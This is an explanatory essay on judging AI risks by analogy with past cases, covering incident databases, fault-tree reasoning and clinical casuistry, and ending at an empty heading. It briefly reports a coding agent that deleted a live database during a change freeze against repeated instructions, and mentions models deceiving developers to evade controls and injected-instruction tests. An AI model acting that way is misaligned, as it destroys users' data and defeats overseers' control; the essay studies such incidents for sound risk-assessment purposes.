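# Reasoning from precedent cases in AI risk assessment

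## How an earlier case supports a judgment about a new AI system

Reasoning from precedent means judging a new situation by comparing it with an earlier one whose outcome is known. Doctors, judges and engineers have long done this, and so do people who assess AI risks. To judge whether a new AI system may hurt someone, an assessor often starts with a system that already has, or with a similar product that has run for years without visible trouble. The new system, in the setting where people will use it, is the *target*. The earlier case is the *source case*, and it becomes a *precedent* when someone offers it as a reason to judge the target the same way. Many source cases are *incidents*, events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Several organisations keep *case libraries*, collections of past incidents, uses or rulings, so that assessors don't have to rely on memory.

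NIST, the US standards agency, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. An AI risk assessment is an attempt to estimate both for the harms a system could do. The organisation that builds, sells or uses the system normally carries it out, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) address their guidance on AI impact assessments to those organisations. Some frameworks also require assessment by independent outsiders under certain conditions (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the organisation makes a first go/no-go decision after studying the system's setting and likely impacts, and should repeat the exercise as uses change. The same document, which NIST is now revising, lists "past uses of AI systems in similar contexts" and public incident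 reports among the grounds for estimating how likely and how large each impact is. That entry does not specify how an assessor should draw conclusions about the new use from the old one.

In an invented example, a city benefits office handles claims for rent support and emergency payments. It wants to buy a large language model that would read each claim and its attached documents, sort it into a queue (pay, ask for more evidence, probably refuse) and draft the decision letter. A caseworker would then sign the letter, change it or discard it. Some claimants write in languages that no caseworker reads. A risk officer at the city has a few weeks to advise on the purchase.

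### The inference in premises

The officer looks through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the paper that introduced it, describes one entry in which a social network's automatic translation turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them", and the user was arrested. The officer thinks this matters for the benefits office. Spelled out, the argument runs:

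1. In the source case the system and its setting had certain features, and a harm followed.
2. Those features helped bring the harm about.
3. The target shares them.
4. Nothing in the target blocks the harm.
5. So the target risks the same harm.

Textbooks usually give a version of this argument with fewer conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes it this way: one thing (the source) resembles another (the target) in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature or one like it. This pattern admits too many bad arguments. In a counterexample the entry takes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as" among swans has the same formal properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent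 line segments to do so. Mary Hesse, writing in 1966, therefore required a causal link in the source between the shared features and the outcome, and no known difference in anything essential to it. Paul Bartha's later account doesn't require the link to be causal, since mathematicians argue by analogy too, but it still requires a clear connection in the source and no "critical disanalogy" in the target. Premises 2 to 4 state these conditions in terms of harm.

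Premise 1 requires a reliable record of what happened. The premise fails if the event did not occur as reported or if the software had little to do with it. Much of the AI Incident Database consists of press articles, and McGregor grouped several reports under each incident partly because people often disagree about how to describe it fairly.

The causal claim in premise 2 is harder to establish. Logs, an official investigation, or a rerun of the system with one feature changed would all be good evidence, but an assessor reading a short incident entry will seldom have any of them. The entry may not say whether the police acted on the translation alone, or whether anyone at the station could read the original post. If somebody did read it and the arrest went ahead anyway, the translation error didn't cause the arrest, and the officer's argument fails. Causes can stay in dispute even after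 a disaster known worldwide. McGregor notes that people disagree on how far technology and how far human factors explain the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which the database also lists.

Some analogies are good even though the cause is unknown. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed correctly that metal points would attract lightning too, although he had no mechanism connecting the twelve properties to this one. An assessor can argue in the same way from features that regularly accompany a harm. But an assessor who does not know which feature caused the harm cannot tell which safeguard would stop it.

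For premise 3, the officer has to study the benefits office through the vendor's documentation, trial runs on old claims, and an afternoon watching caseworkers. The usual mistake is to treat two different arrangements as the same because one phrase describes both. For example, "human review" may mean spending twenty minutes with the whole file in one office and glancing at a summary in another.

Premise 4 concerns safeguards. If the benefits office already sends every foreign-language statement to a human translator before any refusal, the warning is much weaker. But without evidence that the safeguard works, the officer has only a weak reason to dismiss the warning. Ziosi and colleagues describe such evidence as severely limited for the most capable general-purpose systems, because developers devised many of the controls only recently and some have no sustained record in real use.

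Some differences between the earlier case and the new one make the argument stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is today, and so less like Antarctica. Yet the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold hinders life and the microbes survive in spite of it. The same can be true of harm from an AI system. Suppose the arrest happened even though the police had a translator on duty who was supposed to check such posts. A benefits office with no translator would then be less similar to the source case but more exposed to harm.

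"Risks the same harm" can mean that the harm deserves serious investigation or that it has some particular probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises keeping these two senses of plausibility apart. A single well-matched case readily supports the first. NIST's guidance on generative AI, in a passage reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, goes further and treats risks already demonstrated in similar contexts as leading candidates for an assessment of "likely to materialize". One arrest is not enough to support that assessment. It proves that a mistranslation can lead to serious harm, but the officer still has no idea whether this happens once in a thousand translations or once in a billion.

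### Warning, reassuring and classifying

The officer is using the arrest as a *warning precedent*, a case that went wrong and shows that the new system may go wrong too. McGregor built the database mainly for this use. In one of the paper's examples, a product manager specifying a recommender system for children finds an incident in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and writes requirements to prevent a repeat.

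The vendor has a case of its own to offer. A neighbouring city has run the same model for a year, and nobody there knows of a wrongful refusal. This is a *reassuring precedent*, and it looks like the warning turned upside down: same features, no harm, so no harm here. The logic is different, though, and a method from safety engineering makes the difference exact. In fault tree analysis, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, review for use on AI, an analyst starts from an unwanted event and works backward to the combinations of failures that could produce it. A *minimal cut set* is a smallest combination that suffices. For a wrongful refusal at the benefits office, three of them might be:

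- C₁: the model mistranslates a claimant's statement, and the caseworker signs without having anyone read the original.
- C₂: the model overlooks a page of a bank statement, and the caseworker relies on its summary.
- C₃: the council raises the income limit, the model goes on drafting from the old one, and the caseworker does not notice.

Write H for the harm and suppose there are n cut sets in all. The harm occurs if at least one of them is complete:

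H = C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₙ

It stays away only if every one of them is broken:

not H = (not C₁) and (not C₂) and … and (not Cₙ)

The officer can justify a warning with one combination of causes that could occur in the target, but the vendor can justify reassurance only if every such combination would fail to occur there, including any that nobody has written down. The vendor therefore needs to strengthen premise 2 from "these features helped cause the harm" to "these features were enough to prevent the harm by every route", and premise 4 from "nothing in the target blocks the harm" to "nothing in the target opens a new route to it".

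The neighbouring city's year of use falls well short of this. If nearly all its claimants write in English, the first combination hardly had a chance to occur, and if its income limit stayed the same, neither did the third. The year is some evidence about how the model handles bank statements, provided that somebody in that city would have noticed a wrongful refusal. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the wider mistake of believing that the past contains every harm that could occur. A vendor can still cite a reassuring precedent honestly by making a narrower claim. The neighbouring city's year could support the claim that the model reads bank statements acceptably, but not the claim that it is safe for your office.

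Assessors also use source cases to classify a target. The conclusion is a category, such as "high-risk", that determines how much scrutiny the target gets, and assessors can reach it without predicting a harm. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), a survey of software that solves problems by reusing past cases, describes the simplest procedure, which gives a new item the class of the most similar past case without modification. Suppose the city once put a tool that ranked families for social housing into its strictest review tier. Whether the claims model belongs in the same tier depends on why the housing tool was put there. If the reason was that an error could cut people off from support they depend on, the claims model belongs there too. If the reason was that the housing tool drew on police records, the precedent gives no reason to put the claims model there. Instead of a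 causal premise, this argument needs a premise about which features were the reason for the earlier classification. Assessors look for evidence of this in the earlier decision and its stated reasons, and the argument fails when the reasons are missing or do not apply to the new system.

### Rules, hazard analyses and frequencies

Applying a rule needs no source case. If city policy requires an outside audit of any system that drafts refusals, the officer only has to check whether this one does. But rules are often based on cases. In what Aristotle called the argument from example, a speaker moves from a past war between neighbours that turned out badly to the general claim that war against neighbours is bad, and then to a verdict on the war now under discussion. Once the general claim is secure, the speaker no longer needs the old war as evidence. Aristotle's separate argument from likeness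 goes straight from case to case. It suits an assessor who can see that two deployments are alike in some way that matters but cannot yet write the rule.

A hazard analysis starts from the target's own design. In a hazard and operability study, engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process and ask what would happen if it deviated from its intended behaviour in that way. Touzet and colleagues sketch an early-stage analysis of a system much like the benefits office's, an AI tool for allocating health care or welfare. They trace biased training data to discriminatory allocation, centralised personal data to mass breaches, and opaque decisions to a loss of public trust and then civil unrest. None of these chains rests on a particular past event, so the method can turn up a harm that has never happened anywhere. For the same reason, the analyst may find it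 hard to tell which chains are more than imaginable. A source case shows that one chain is, because the harm has already happened to someone. The two approaches work well together, since the officer can take the arrest as a reason to look hard at translation and apply the guidewords to everything else.

An assessor who uses a frequency counts outcomes across many past cases and can ignore mechanisms. If 300 benefits offices had installed such models and 12 had later discovered large-scale wrongful refusals, the officer could start from 4 per cent without knowing why any of the 12 went wrong. That calculation depends on counting the 288 offices that discovered no such problem, which a library of incidents does not include.

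### From retrieval to judgment

The premises describe a finished argument, which people reach in stages. In *Analogy*, an overview of the research, the psychologist Gentner (2025) distinguishes three stages: retrieval, mapping and evaluation. Aamodt and Plaza distinguish four: retrieving a case, reusing it, revising the result and retaining what was learned. Together, the two accounts give a sequence that fits risk assessment fairly well.

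*Retrieval* is finding a source case, in memory or in a library. The officer who searches a database for "benefits" will probably miss the mistranslated greeting, because it took place on a social network. People also mostly recall cases that resemble the new one on the surface. Some newer software, such as *RiskLens* (2026), is designed to help by ranking past incidents according to a planned product's technical, operational and user-facing attributes.

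In *mapping*, the officer matches the parts of the two cases. The user's post corresponds to the claimant's written statement, the automatic translation to the model's summary, the police to the caseworker, and the arrest to a refusal or a fraud referral. Gentner reports that comparing two cases side by side also makes differences between matching parts stand out. Here, the police faced an apparent threat and may have thought delay was dangerous, whereas a caseworker can usually wait a day for a translator.

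The next step is *inference*. Anything that is part of the matched structure in the source but has no counterpart yet in the target becomes a candidate to carry over. Here, the candidate is that caseworkers will act on a fluent, mistaken summary because nothing about it looks wrong. The benefits office has not bought the model yet, so nobody has seen this happen there.

The officer then has to make an *adjustment*, because the harm will take a different form. The source case led to an arrest, whereas a mistake here could leave a claimant without rent money for some weeks. The new system would also translate a stream of claims rather than one post, so a small error rate could affect many people. Translation software has improved a great deal since McGregor wrote, in 2020, that no technology could prevent this kind of mistake, so the officer should expect fewer errors than the source case suggests.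 The remedy changes too. McGregor mentions labelling machine-translated text, which might make a reader pause over an odd post but would do little for a caseworker who sees the label on forty files a day.

*Judgment* is the last step. Gentner gives three tests for an inference carried over from an earlier case: the matching must be consistent, the inference must not contradict known facts about the target, and it should bear on the goal at hand. If the inference fails the second test, the officer may have to start again. For example, if trial runs show that the vendor's model declines to summarise statements in languages it handles badly, the original inference is wrong, and the concern becomes what happens to claims whose statements it won't summarise. If the model summarises everything with equal fluency, the officer might advise the city to buy it on condition that someone who reads the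 language checks the original statement before the city sends any refusal. Either way, the assessment becomes a new case, which the next officer can retrieve if the city files it with its reasons.

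## What libraries of AI incidents and use cases record

The argument for keeping libraries of AI incidents comes from aviation. In 2020 McGregor argued that companies kept repeating mistakes with AI because the field, unlike aviation, had no shared record of its failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board keeps a public database of air accidents that includes the weather, the aircraft, the phase of flight and the findings of expert investigators. It also covers near-accidents, such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. McGregor reports that airline deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, and credits such records with part of the fall. If AI developers could look up what had gone wrong for others, they could design against it, and nobody who launched a risky product could claim that the risks were unknown to them.

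The comparison with aviation is an argument from precedent, and its causal premise is doubtful. Air accident records are useful largely because specialists investigate each crash. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that AI has no such investigators. Its databases rely mainly on news and trade reporting, which seldom contains enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same fault. The AI Incident Database has invited the companies involved to add their own accounts, but only 5.8 per cent of the incidents added since then have an official response. McGregor conceded that aircraft accidents happen in one well-defined setting, while people can use AI in any setting.

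The analogy works better where AI enters an industry that already has investigators. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae used regulators' published investigations to identify 24 sources of risk, some of them organisational or cultural. No such documents exist for most AI incidents. Richards and colleagues conclude that people can learn more from the database about how companies, victims and lawmakers react to a harm than about how to prevent it.

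### Five libraries

The AI Incident Database, where the benefits officer found the mistranslated greeting, belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit set up to develop it. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it documents an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". To decide whether a system is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They normally leave out failed benchmark tests, security demonstrations that hurt nobody and routine outages. They do not judge whether an allegation is true.

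By mid-November 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828. This is only a rough count, because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates. Growth is also uneven. Atherton (2026) reported 148 new numbers for May to July, including a cluster from Kosovo that resulted more from the editors' searching than from a rise in failures there.

The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) grew out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who works in reputation management. Its curators select cases by hand from public sources, mostly media coverage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition, which covers sudden events that become public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and that cause "or potentially" cause harm. The repository held more than 2,200 incidents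 in October 2026, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) object to entries that involve no AI failure, such as smog from the gas turbines of an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft one. Such entries are useful to someone studying AI companies but would inflate a count of harmful AI systems.

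The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, formerly the AI Incidents Monitor. It calls an event an *incident* if an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, and a *hazard* if it plausibly could lead to harm. The listed harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software collects events that mention AI from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models then sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, write the summaries and group duplicates.

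This method produces many entries of very mixed value. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 in early December 2026, nearly 2,000 more than in mid-September. One of the newest, labelled a hazard, was a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI could drive humanity extinct. Press coverage also affects the labels and the count. If the models classify articles about the same event differently, the event takes the most common label, and an article that appears more than four days afterwards may well become a separate entry.

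The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database, so an event that appears in both is a single case. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository use a language model to relabel the incidents. By March 2026 the tracker covered 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*).

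*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller, more specialised library of 487 records, complete to early September 2026. Most concern *agents*, AI systems that act through tools such as a browser or a programming environment. The compilers work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents, and they declare this conflict of interest. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and merged 602 candidates into the final set. They admitted a case only if they could retrieve a source and quote the passage that supported it. Their definition of an incident includes weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without hurting anyone, which the AI Incident Database would normally classify as "issues". Someone suffered a consequence in 184 of the 487 cases.

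Legal definitions are narrower than most of these. Sidhu and colleagues report that an event counts as a "serious incident" under the EU's 2024 AI Act only if it has already caused harm, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 also covers some events in which nobody is hurt, such as when an advanced model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A library built from compulsory reports would therefore contain different cases from one built from news coverage.

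The five libraries also have different fields. The table leaves out titles, dates and free-text summaries.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MIT tracker | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and setting | developer, deployer, systems implicated | developer, deployer, technology, purpose, sector, country | industry, business function, task, country | main purpose of the AI | vendor, type of agent, capabilities, autonomy |
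| Cause | optional labels | none | none | human or AI, intended or not, before or after deployment | trigger, and whether the AI or a person acted |
| Harm | who was harmed | type of harm, for paying members | type of harm, who was affected | severity for ten types of harm, EU risk level | consequences, and whether real or only demonstrated |
| Safeguards | none | none | none | none | controls in place, whether the event bypassed them |
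| Extent of use | none | none | none | none | none |

### One record, field by field

Incident 1825 in the AI Incident Database concerns a driverless bus in Toyooka, Japan. An assessor for another town planning a similar service might find this record.

The *title* identifies the vehicle, an Autonomous a2z ROii, and the event, a collision with a roadside stone wall during a passenger trial. The attached *report* is the city's own notice, which puts the collision at 11:31 a.m. on 9 November 2026, the day the service opened, and gives the exact bus stop. Together they support the first premise of the inference, that the event happened, about as well as any record could. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to prefer primary documents like this notice, but add that an institution may report events reliably and still protect itself on the question of blame.

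The notice also contains an *account of the event*. The bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and struck the wall. The city says the cause is unknown and under investigation, so the second premise, about what caused the harm, is still open. The sensors may have missed the wall, or the software may have detected it and misjudged the gap. The lane may also have had no room for the manoeuvre, in which case the bus should have stopped. A town with wide roads could disregard this last possibility, but not the possibility that the sensors missed the wall.

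Under the guide, editors should name the company, the operator and the product in the *developer*, *deployer* and *implicated systems* fields, and add a general class such as "automated driving systems". The assessor can use these entries to check part of the third premise, that the target shares the relevant features, such as whether the two towns are buying the same bus. But the database has no field for street width, speed or software version, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change a great deal while keeping its name.

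The *harmed parties* field records who was harmed or nearly harmed. Six passengers were aboard and nobody was hurt. The only information about safeguards is that the notice excludes "operator and safety officer" from its count of passengers. It does not record whether either of them tried to stop the bus or had time to. If the second town also plans to put a safety officer on board, its assessor cannot use this record to judge the fourth premise, whether the officer would block the harm.

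The service had opened that morning, so the assessor knows it had run for a few hours at most. The record does not include the number of other ROii buses in service elsewhere, so the assessor cannot use it to estimate how often they crash. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA, which collects aviation's voluntary reports, likewise does not regard them as a basis for estimating how often events occur.

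Some records contain more about the cause. The AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* listing includes a summary of Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which allegedly ranked women lower. According to the summary, Amazon trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them reportedly from men. An assessor can check another hiring tool for the same failure mechanism. But this detail is in a free-text summary, which the guide limits to about 500 characters, so anyone looking for every case with that mechanism has to guess which words the editors used.

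Evidence about safeguards is scarce partly because of what the database counts. Editors count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. Editors also treat an error in a private draft as an ordinary product fault if someone catches it before use. The database would therefore not record a caseworker correcting a mistaken refusal letter before it goes out, although the officer in the benefits office would want to know how often that happens. The OECD monitor does include some successful defences. In December 2026 it listed a set of AI-driven attacks on two Greek ministries as a hazard, although the national cybersecurity authority had stopped them. The summary credits "rapid response and operational readiness", which is too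 vague for another ministry to copy.

### Sorting by cause or by harm

An assessor who browses a library by category will find different precedents under different classification schemes. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme, available in the AI Incident Database, classifies a case by what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. Coders mark each label as "known" or "potential". Another scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, classifies cases by harm and separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones.

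A scheme based on harm groups the mistranslated greeting with other wrongful arrests, including those that followed a false match by facial recognition, and puts a wrongly refused rent payment under financial loss. A scheme based on technical failure groups the greeting with other translation errors. The benefits officer needs the scheme based on technical failure, because the worry is that an official will act on a mistaken text. A police force reviewing its use of AI would learn more from the one based on harm. Sidhu and colleagues therefore see no harm in having several taxonomies, as long as a library can apply them side by side.

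Nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the whole AI Incident Database. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly every record had its basic fields filled in, but that the taxonomy labels were filled in inconsistently. A search by failure type therefore returns only the cases that somebody labeled.

Careful reviewers also label the same case differently. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents from the same reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.31 on the severity of the harm, conventionally described as "fair", and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU AI Act, described as "moderate". Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate of either score, but an assessor should hesitate to base an argument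 on a severity label without rereading the reports.

The same study compared eight language models' labels with those the reviewers agreed on after discussion. On severity and cause, several models agreed with those labels as closely as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. On the EU risk level, four of the eight did worse than chance. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level of agreement on all five of the tracker's taxonomies. Because they had refined the instructions on the same ten incidents, they plan to check the result on new ones.

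Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on technical methods and designed before the transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the scheme solves this but makes old and new records harder to compare. The October 2026 edition of Atherton and McGregor's guide adds terms for agents and coding assistants but doesn't require editors to relabel earlier incidents, so an assessor who searches by one of these terms may miss older cases that fit it. Even the new Agent Incident Registry has 113 of its 487 triggers under "other".

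### Requiring fields on mechanism

Kumar and colleagues built their registry because the general libraries do not consistently record how an agent caused harm. Their coders must record what triggered the event, whether the AI or a person took the decisive action, how independently the AI was working and which controls were in place. If the sources don't give this information, the coders enter "unknown" so that readers don't mistake a blank for evidence that no control existed.

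In one record, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The record's coders classed the agent as semi-autonomous because it had issued several consequential commands without approval for each one while working on a task a user had given it. This record is more useful than the bus record because an assessor considering an agent that can edit a city's claims files would know to ask whether a person approves each deletion, and whether a freeze is a technical lock or just an instruction to the model.

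Fields that record how an incident happened can also show what a safety test leaves out. No attacker was involved in 92 of the registry's records, and 87 of those events did real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests that all involve an attacker hiding instructions in material an agent reads. A good score on InjecAgent would therefore be no evidence against a failure like Replit's.

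The benefits office's model would only draft letters for a caseworker to sign. The closest group in the registry is the 36 records in which a person acted on an AI's output, 31 of which involved real harm. The officer can read these records to learn how the harm came about, but the high share of harmful cases reflects which events become public and doesn't show how often such arrangements fail. The registry would be little help in assessing older scoring software, because its compilers exclude non-generative systems that rank people or decide who is eligible.

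Public reports rarely contain the information needed to fill some of the required fields, though Kumar and colleagues make a good case that assessors need it. The sources do not show how the controls performed in 390 of the 487 cases, and the field for the tools an agent could use is "unknown" in all 487. The coders also marked nearly a quarter of the records as debatable on who or what had acted. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second could see those labels while checking them, so there is no measure of how far independent coders would agree. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the missing information could come from logs of what users and agents did, and from internal records of changes in permissions, safeguards and approvals.

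### Catalogues of uses

Some governments list the AI systems they use, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Agarwal and Nene mention public registers in Amsterdam, Helsinki and Chile, and the EU AI Act provides for a European database of high-risk systems. According to a Carnegie Mellon University (2026) presentation to a NIST workshop, government registers typically record a system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the techniques it uses and the parties responsible for it.

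Such an entry, like the European Commission's worked examples of high-risk uses, describes a deployment but not its outcome. Because a register of this kind has no place to record a harm, the entry can't serve as a warning or a reassurance. The benefits officer could still use one to find other cities with a similar model and ask their staff what has gone wrong and what the caseworkers catch. The Carnegie Mellon presentation proposes linking registered systems to incident reports. If they were linked, the officer could also see which systems have no reported incident.

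## Paradigm cases in moral reasoning and clinical ethics

Even with a perfect library of incidents, the benefits officer would still not know whether a city may let software draft refusals of rent support, or on what conditions. Hospitals regularly face such questions. Some of the ethicists who advise them use *casuistry*, a method of moral reasoning that starts from particular cases instead of a general theory. Casuists reason from *paradigm cases*, clear cases on which nearly everyone agrees. Tremblay (1999), in *The New Casuistry*, recommends the method to lawyers partly because they can use it without first deciding whether Kant or the utilitarians were right.

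The casuists of early modern Europe left no account of their method. Albert Jonsen, an ethicist who trained as a Jesuit, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin reconstructed it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Jonsen later divided it into steps, which *Casuistry as bioethical method* (Braunack-Mayer, 2001) summarises. The casuist first decides what kind of question the case raises and describes the circumstances (who is involved, what they propose to do, where and when). The casuist then identifies the *maxims*, rough moral rules people would cite in such a situation, such as "persons have a right to take their own risks", and looks for paradigm cases that resemble the new one. Jonsen defines a paradigm as a case with clear circumstances, an unambiguous maxim, and a verdict whose objections almost any observer would find weak. *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* (Jonsen, 1991) calls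 the ordered series of similar cases a *taxonomy*. The verdict depends on how the new case resembles and differs from the paradigm.

The more closely a new case resembles a paradigm, the firmer the verdict. Even a firm verdict is only a presumption, which stands until someone points out a circumstance that defeats it. Jonsen and Toulmin treat maxims the same way, as rules that hold with certainty only in typical conditions.

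### A newborn in intensive care

Arras's *Methods in Bioethics* (2017) works through the case of Robert Johnson, whose mother, a drug addict, gave birth to him and a twin at 28 weeks. The twin died. Ten months later Robert weighed 6.6 pounds and depended on a ventilator. He had suffered bleeding in the brain, strokes and seizures, and his gut did not absorb food. A surgeon spent two hours trying to place a catheter to feed him through the bloodstream, then gave up. The doctors and nurses had come to feel that they were torturing him. His parents, who still hoped to take him home, insisted that the staff do everything possible.

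The case belongs under the heading "termination of treatment". The maxim that parents should normally make medical decisions for their children conflicts here with the maxim that doctors need not offer futile treatment, so the casuist turns to paradigms. At one end of the series is the ordinary case of well-informed, well-meaning parents, to whom everyone agrees that doctors should defer. At the other end is the case of a child the unit had treated some years earlier. The child had trisomy 18, a chromosomal disorder that the team regarded as fatal, and intestines that lay outside the body. The parents wanted surgery because it was "God's will", but the whole team agreed to refuse because the operation would have caused great pain and brought no benefit.

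The team judged that Robert's case was closer to the trisomy case. The two children had different conditions, but in both cases the staff thought further treatment was futile and very burdensome, the features that had justified overriding the parents in the trisomy case. A new fact could still rebut the judgment. If another specialist had found that Robert's gut was likely to recover, treatment would no longer have looked futile, and the maxim about parents would have regained its force.

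A paradigm can also help identify exceptions to a rule. Arras (1994), in *Principles and Particularity*, takes the Nazi hypothermia experiments as a paradigm of wrongful research, from which one might conclude that research always requires the subject's consent. But the director of a nursing home might want to film patients with Alzheimer's disease at meals to find out why they refuse food. These patients can't give informed consent, but they are not prisoners awaiting execution, the study would not injure them, their families have agreed, and an ethics committee will oversee it. The casuist can conclude that the study differs enough from the paradigm to go ahead, and so add an exception to the rule about consent.

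### Probabilism and Pascal's attack

Case reasoning of this kind reached its height in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, especially among Jesuits. Its reputation suffered from its association with *probabilism*, a doctrine that the Dominican theologian Bartolomé de Medina formulated in 1577. Under this doctrine, someone who did not know whether an act was permissible could follow an opinion that had respectable authority behind it, even if the opposite opinion was more probable. Anyone who wanted permission could therefore look for one learned author who gave it.

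Blaise Pascal attacked casuistry in his *Provincial Letters*, eighteen pseudonymous pamphlets published in 1656 and 1657. In the seventh, a Jesuit explains that a gentleman challenged to a duel may walk to the appointed field intending to take a stroll, and defend himself if someone happens to attack him there. Pascal was not neutral, since he wrote the letters to defend a theologian whom the Jesuits opposed. But the trick in his example is real. The casuist redescribes the case until the rule against duelling no longer covers it, without changing the rule or the facts. In 1738 Viscount Bolingbroke complained that casuistry "destroys, by distinctions and exceptions, all morality", and Tremblay quotes a 1945 reference work that still gave "quibbling" as one of the word's meanings.

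Jonsen and Toulmin reply that Pascal exposed the abuse of a sound method. That seems fair, but the method contains no safeguard against the abuse. A vendor that finds nine unfavourable assessments of its product and one favourable one, and shows the city only the favourable one, is doing what probabilism allowed. The safeguard has to come from outside the method, for instance from a rule that the vendor must disclose all ten.

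### What the commissioners agreed on

Jonsen and Toulmin came to casuistry through their work for a National Commission, which the US Congress set up in the mid-1970s to recommend rules for research on human subjects, including children and prisoners. Jonsen was one of the eleven commissioners, and Toulmin was a consultant. In their account, the commissioners saw particular cases in much the same way, but the moment the discussion "soared to the level of 'principles,' they went their separate ways". The National Academies quote Toulmin as saying that the commissioners usually agreed "even about quite detailed recommendations".

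Defenders of casuistry have relied heavily on this story, but the evidence for it is thin. Braunack-Mayer points out that it comes from two participants' reports of what they saw, without the other commissioners' views of what they were doing. The group was also select, with experts in medicine, law and theology debating problems that most people never face.

This account is complicated by the recollection of another participant, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who drafted the Belmont Report, the Commission's statement of principles. In an interview published by HHS, the US health department, Beauchamp recalls learning that the commissioners had already identified three principles at a retreat. When he asked the staff director what they meant, the director was not sure, doubted that the Commission was sure either, and told him to find out. This fits the claim that the commissioners shared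 no worked-out theory, but it fits less well with the claim that they disagreed over principles, because they had loosely agreed on three. The retreat took place in February 1976, before the Commission reported on prisoners or children, so the principles were not merely a summary of finished casework.

People who reach the same verdict for different reasons may disagree about the next case. Suppose two city reviewers both reject a system that refuses claims automatically, one because no official is answerable for the refusals and the other because the system makes too many mistakes. The vendor then submits a version that makes just as many mistakes but requires a caseworker's signature. The reviewers now disagree, because they rejected the first system without agreeing on a reason that could serve as a precedent for the second.

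Jonsen and Toulmin also thought that ordinary moral reasoning works by cases. Braunack-Mayer tested this by interviewing 15 general practitioners in South Australia about ethical problems in their work. The 13 usable interviews contained 84 anecdotes, nearly all set in a clinic or hospital. The doctors did reason somewhat like casuists. They compared cases, stated maxims and qualified them when a new story didn't fit. But they mostly lacked paradigms. A paradigm such as the case of Karen Quinlan, whose father went to court in the 1970s to have her respirator removed, has been debated publicly for years, and people know where they agree about it. The doctors' cases were private, and two of the doctors said they never discussed ethical issues with colleagues. The sample was small and consisted of volunteers, but risk officers who rely on a project they remember from an old job are in much the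 same position, since nobody else has had a chance to correct their reading of it.

### Which features matter, and who describes the case

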